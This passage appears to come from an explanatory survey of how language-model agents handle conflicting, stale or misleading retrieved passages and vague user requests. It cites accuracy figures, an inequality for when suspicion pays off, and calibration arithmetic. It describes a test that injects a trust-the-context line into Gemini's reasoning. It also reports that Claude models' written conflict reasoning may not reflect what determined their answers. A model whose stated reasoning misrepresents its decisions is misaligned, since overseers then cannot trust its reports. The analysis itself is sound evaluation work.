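| Swapped name | 58.4% | 79.3% | 88.0% |
| Logical contradiction | 56.0% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Shifted time | 68.8% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Distracting evidence | 68.8% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Average | 63.0% | 73.5% | 78.1% |

A simple warning in the prompt achieved about 70% of the improvement. The five steps made no clear difference for shifted times, the kind of alteration closest to a stale passage. Step 4 helps to explain why, because an old date or an old returns policy doesn't violate history or science.

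The price was high. On unaltered passages, the five steps lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%, and they used about three times as much computing. If *s* is the share of passages that contain an error, the method raises overall accuracy only when

$$15.1\,s>17.7\,(1-s)$$

That requires *s* to be above 54%. In a document store where 5% of the passages are bad, overall accuracy would drop from about 84% to 68% if those passages have the same effect as the altered ones. Pham Van and Tran's system lets an operator set the level of trust, whereas this method applies the same level of suspicion to every passage.

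Chen and colleagues tried using the five steps only when a conflict looked likely. They used a prompt to score how strongly each passage contradicted the model's own answer. This selected 30% of the altered passages for the five steps, and accuracy reached 68.5%. Choosing 30% at random would have given about 67.5%, so the score barely helped find the passages that needed the steps.

The written steps may not show how a model reached its decision, either. When Chen and colleagues inserted the line "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into Gemini's reasoning, its accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The same line barely affected three Claude models, although the five steps had improved their accuracy by 2 to 5 points. Developers therefore can't assume that a Claude model's account of a conflict determined its answer.

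### Asking the user

An unsure agent can also ask the user for clarification. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* separates two kinds of doubt that a single confidence score combines. At each step, the agent reports how confident it is in its next action and, separately, rates how incomplete the user's request seems on a scale from 0 to 1. If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification.

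The study tested this on shopping and household tasks after making half of them vague, for example by removing the colour from a request for a black leather item. Agents were scored by F1, which combines the share of their questions that concerned vague tasks with the share of vague tasks that prompted a question. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over five models, F1 was about 0.28 higher than for agents that reported a single confidence figure.

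The average combines very different results. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the vague requests, up from 30%, while GPT-5.1 did so on only 10.5%, up from 8.5%.

The extra reporting also distracted some agents from their work. Average task success over all five benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, and GPT-5.1's success on simulated websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. In the failures the study examined, agents spent much of their reasoning debating whether the request was complete. Overconfidence also remained, with GPT-5.1's ECE between 0.24 and 0.66 in every combination of method and benchmark.

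This method detects vague requests but not doubtful passages. The customer with the jacket has asked a clear question, so the agent has no reason to ask her anything, and she probably doesn't know which policy is current. A shop could add a separate score for doubtful evidence and send high-scoring cases to an employee. The study didn't test that, and the agent would still need a reason to doubt the passage.

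### A single plausible passage

Suppose the search returns only the 30-day policy, with no date. NOVA's rules don't apply, because nothing contradicts the passage and it seems helpful. Software that picks the newest record can't help when there is only one, and CrEst has no other passages to compare. The five-step method requires the model's own answer, but the model has never learned this shop's policy. BlackSwan, which looks for reasons an action could be wrong, might raise the right suspicion but would have no evidence to confirm it.

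The calibration reward can't solve this either. If the model can't tell a stale passage from a current one, it has to report the same confidence for both. The best it can do is report its average chance of being right over all such passages, which is 86.5% in the invented shop with 5% stale passages. A model that always reports this figure has an ECE of 0 over all questions. But on the stale passages, where it is right 20% of the time, it is still overconfident by 66.5 points, compared with 70 before. A lower figure would narrow that gap but make the model underconfident overall. To do better, the model needs information that differs between the two cases, such as a reliable date or a list of the policies now in force.
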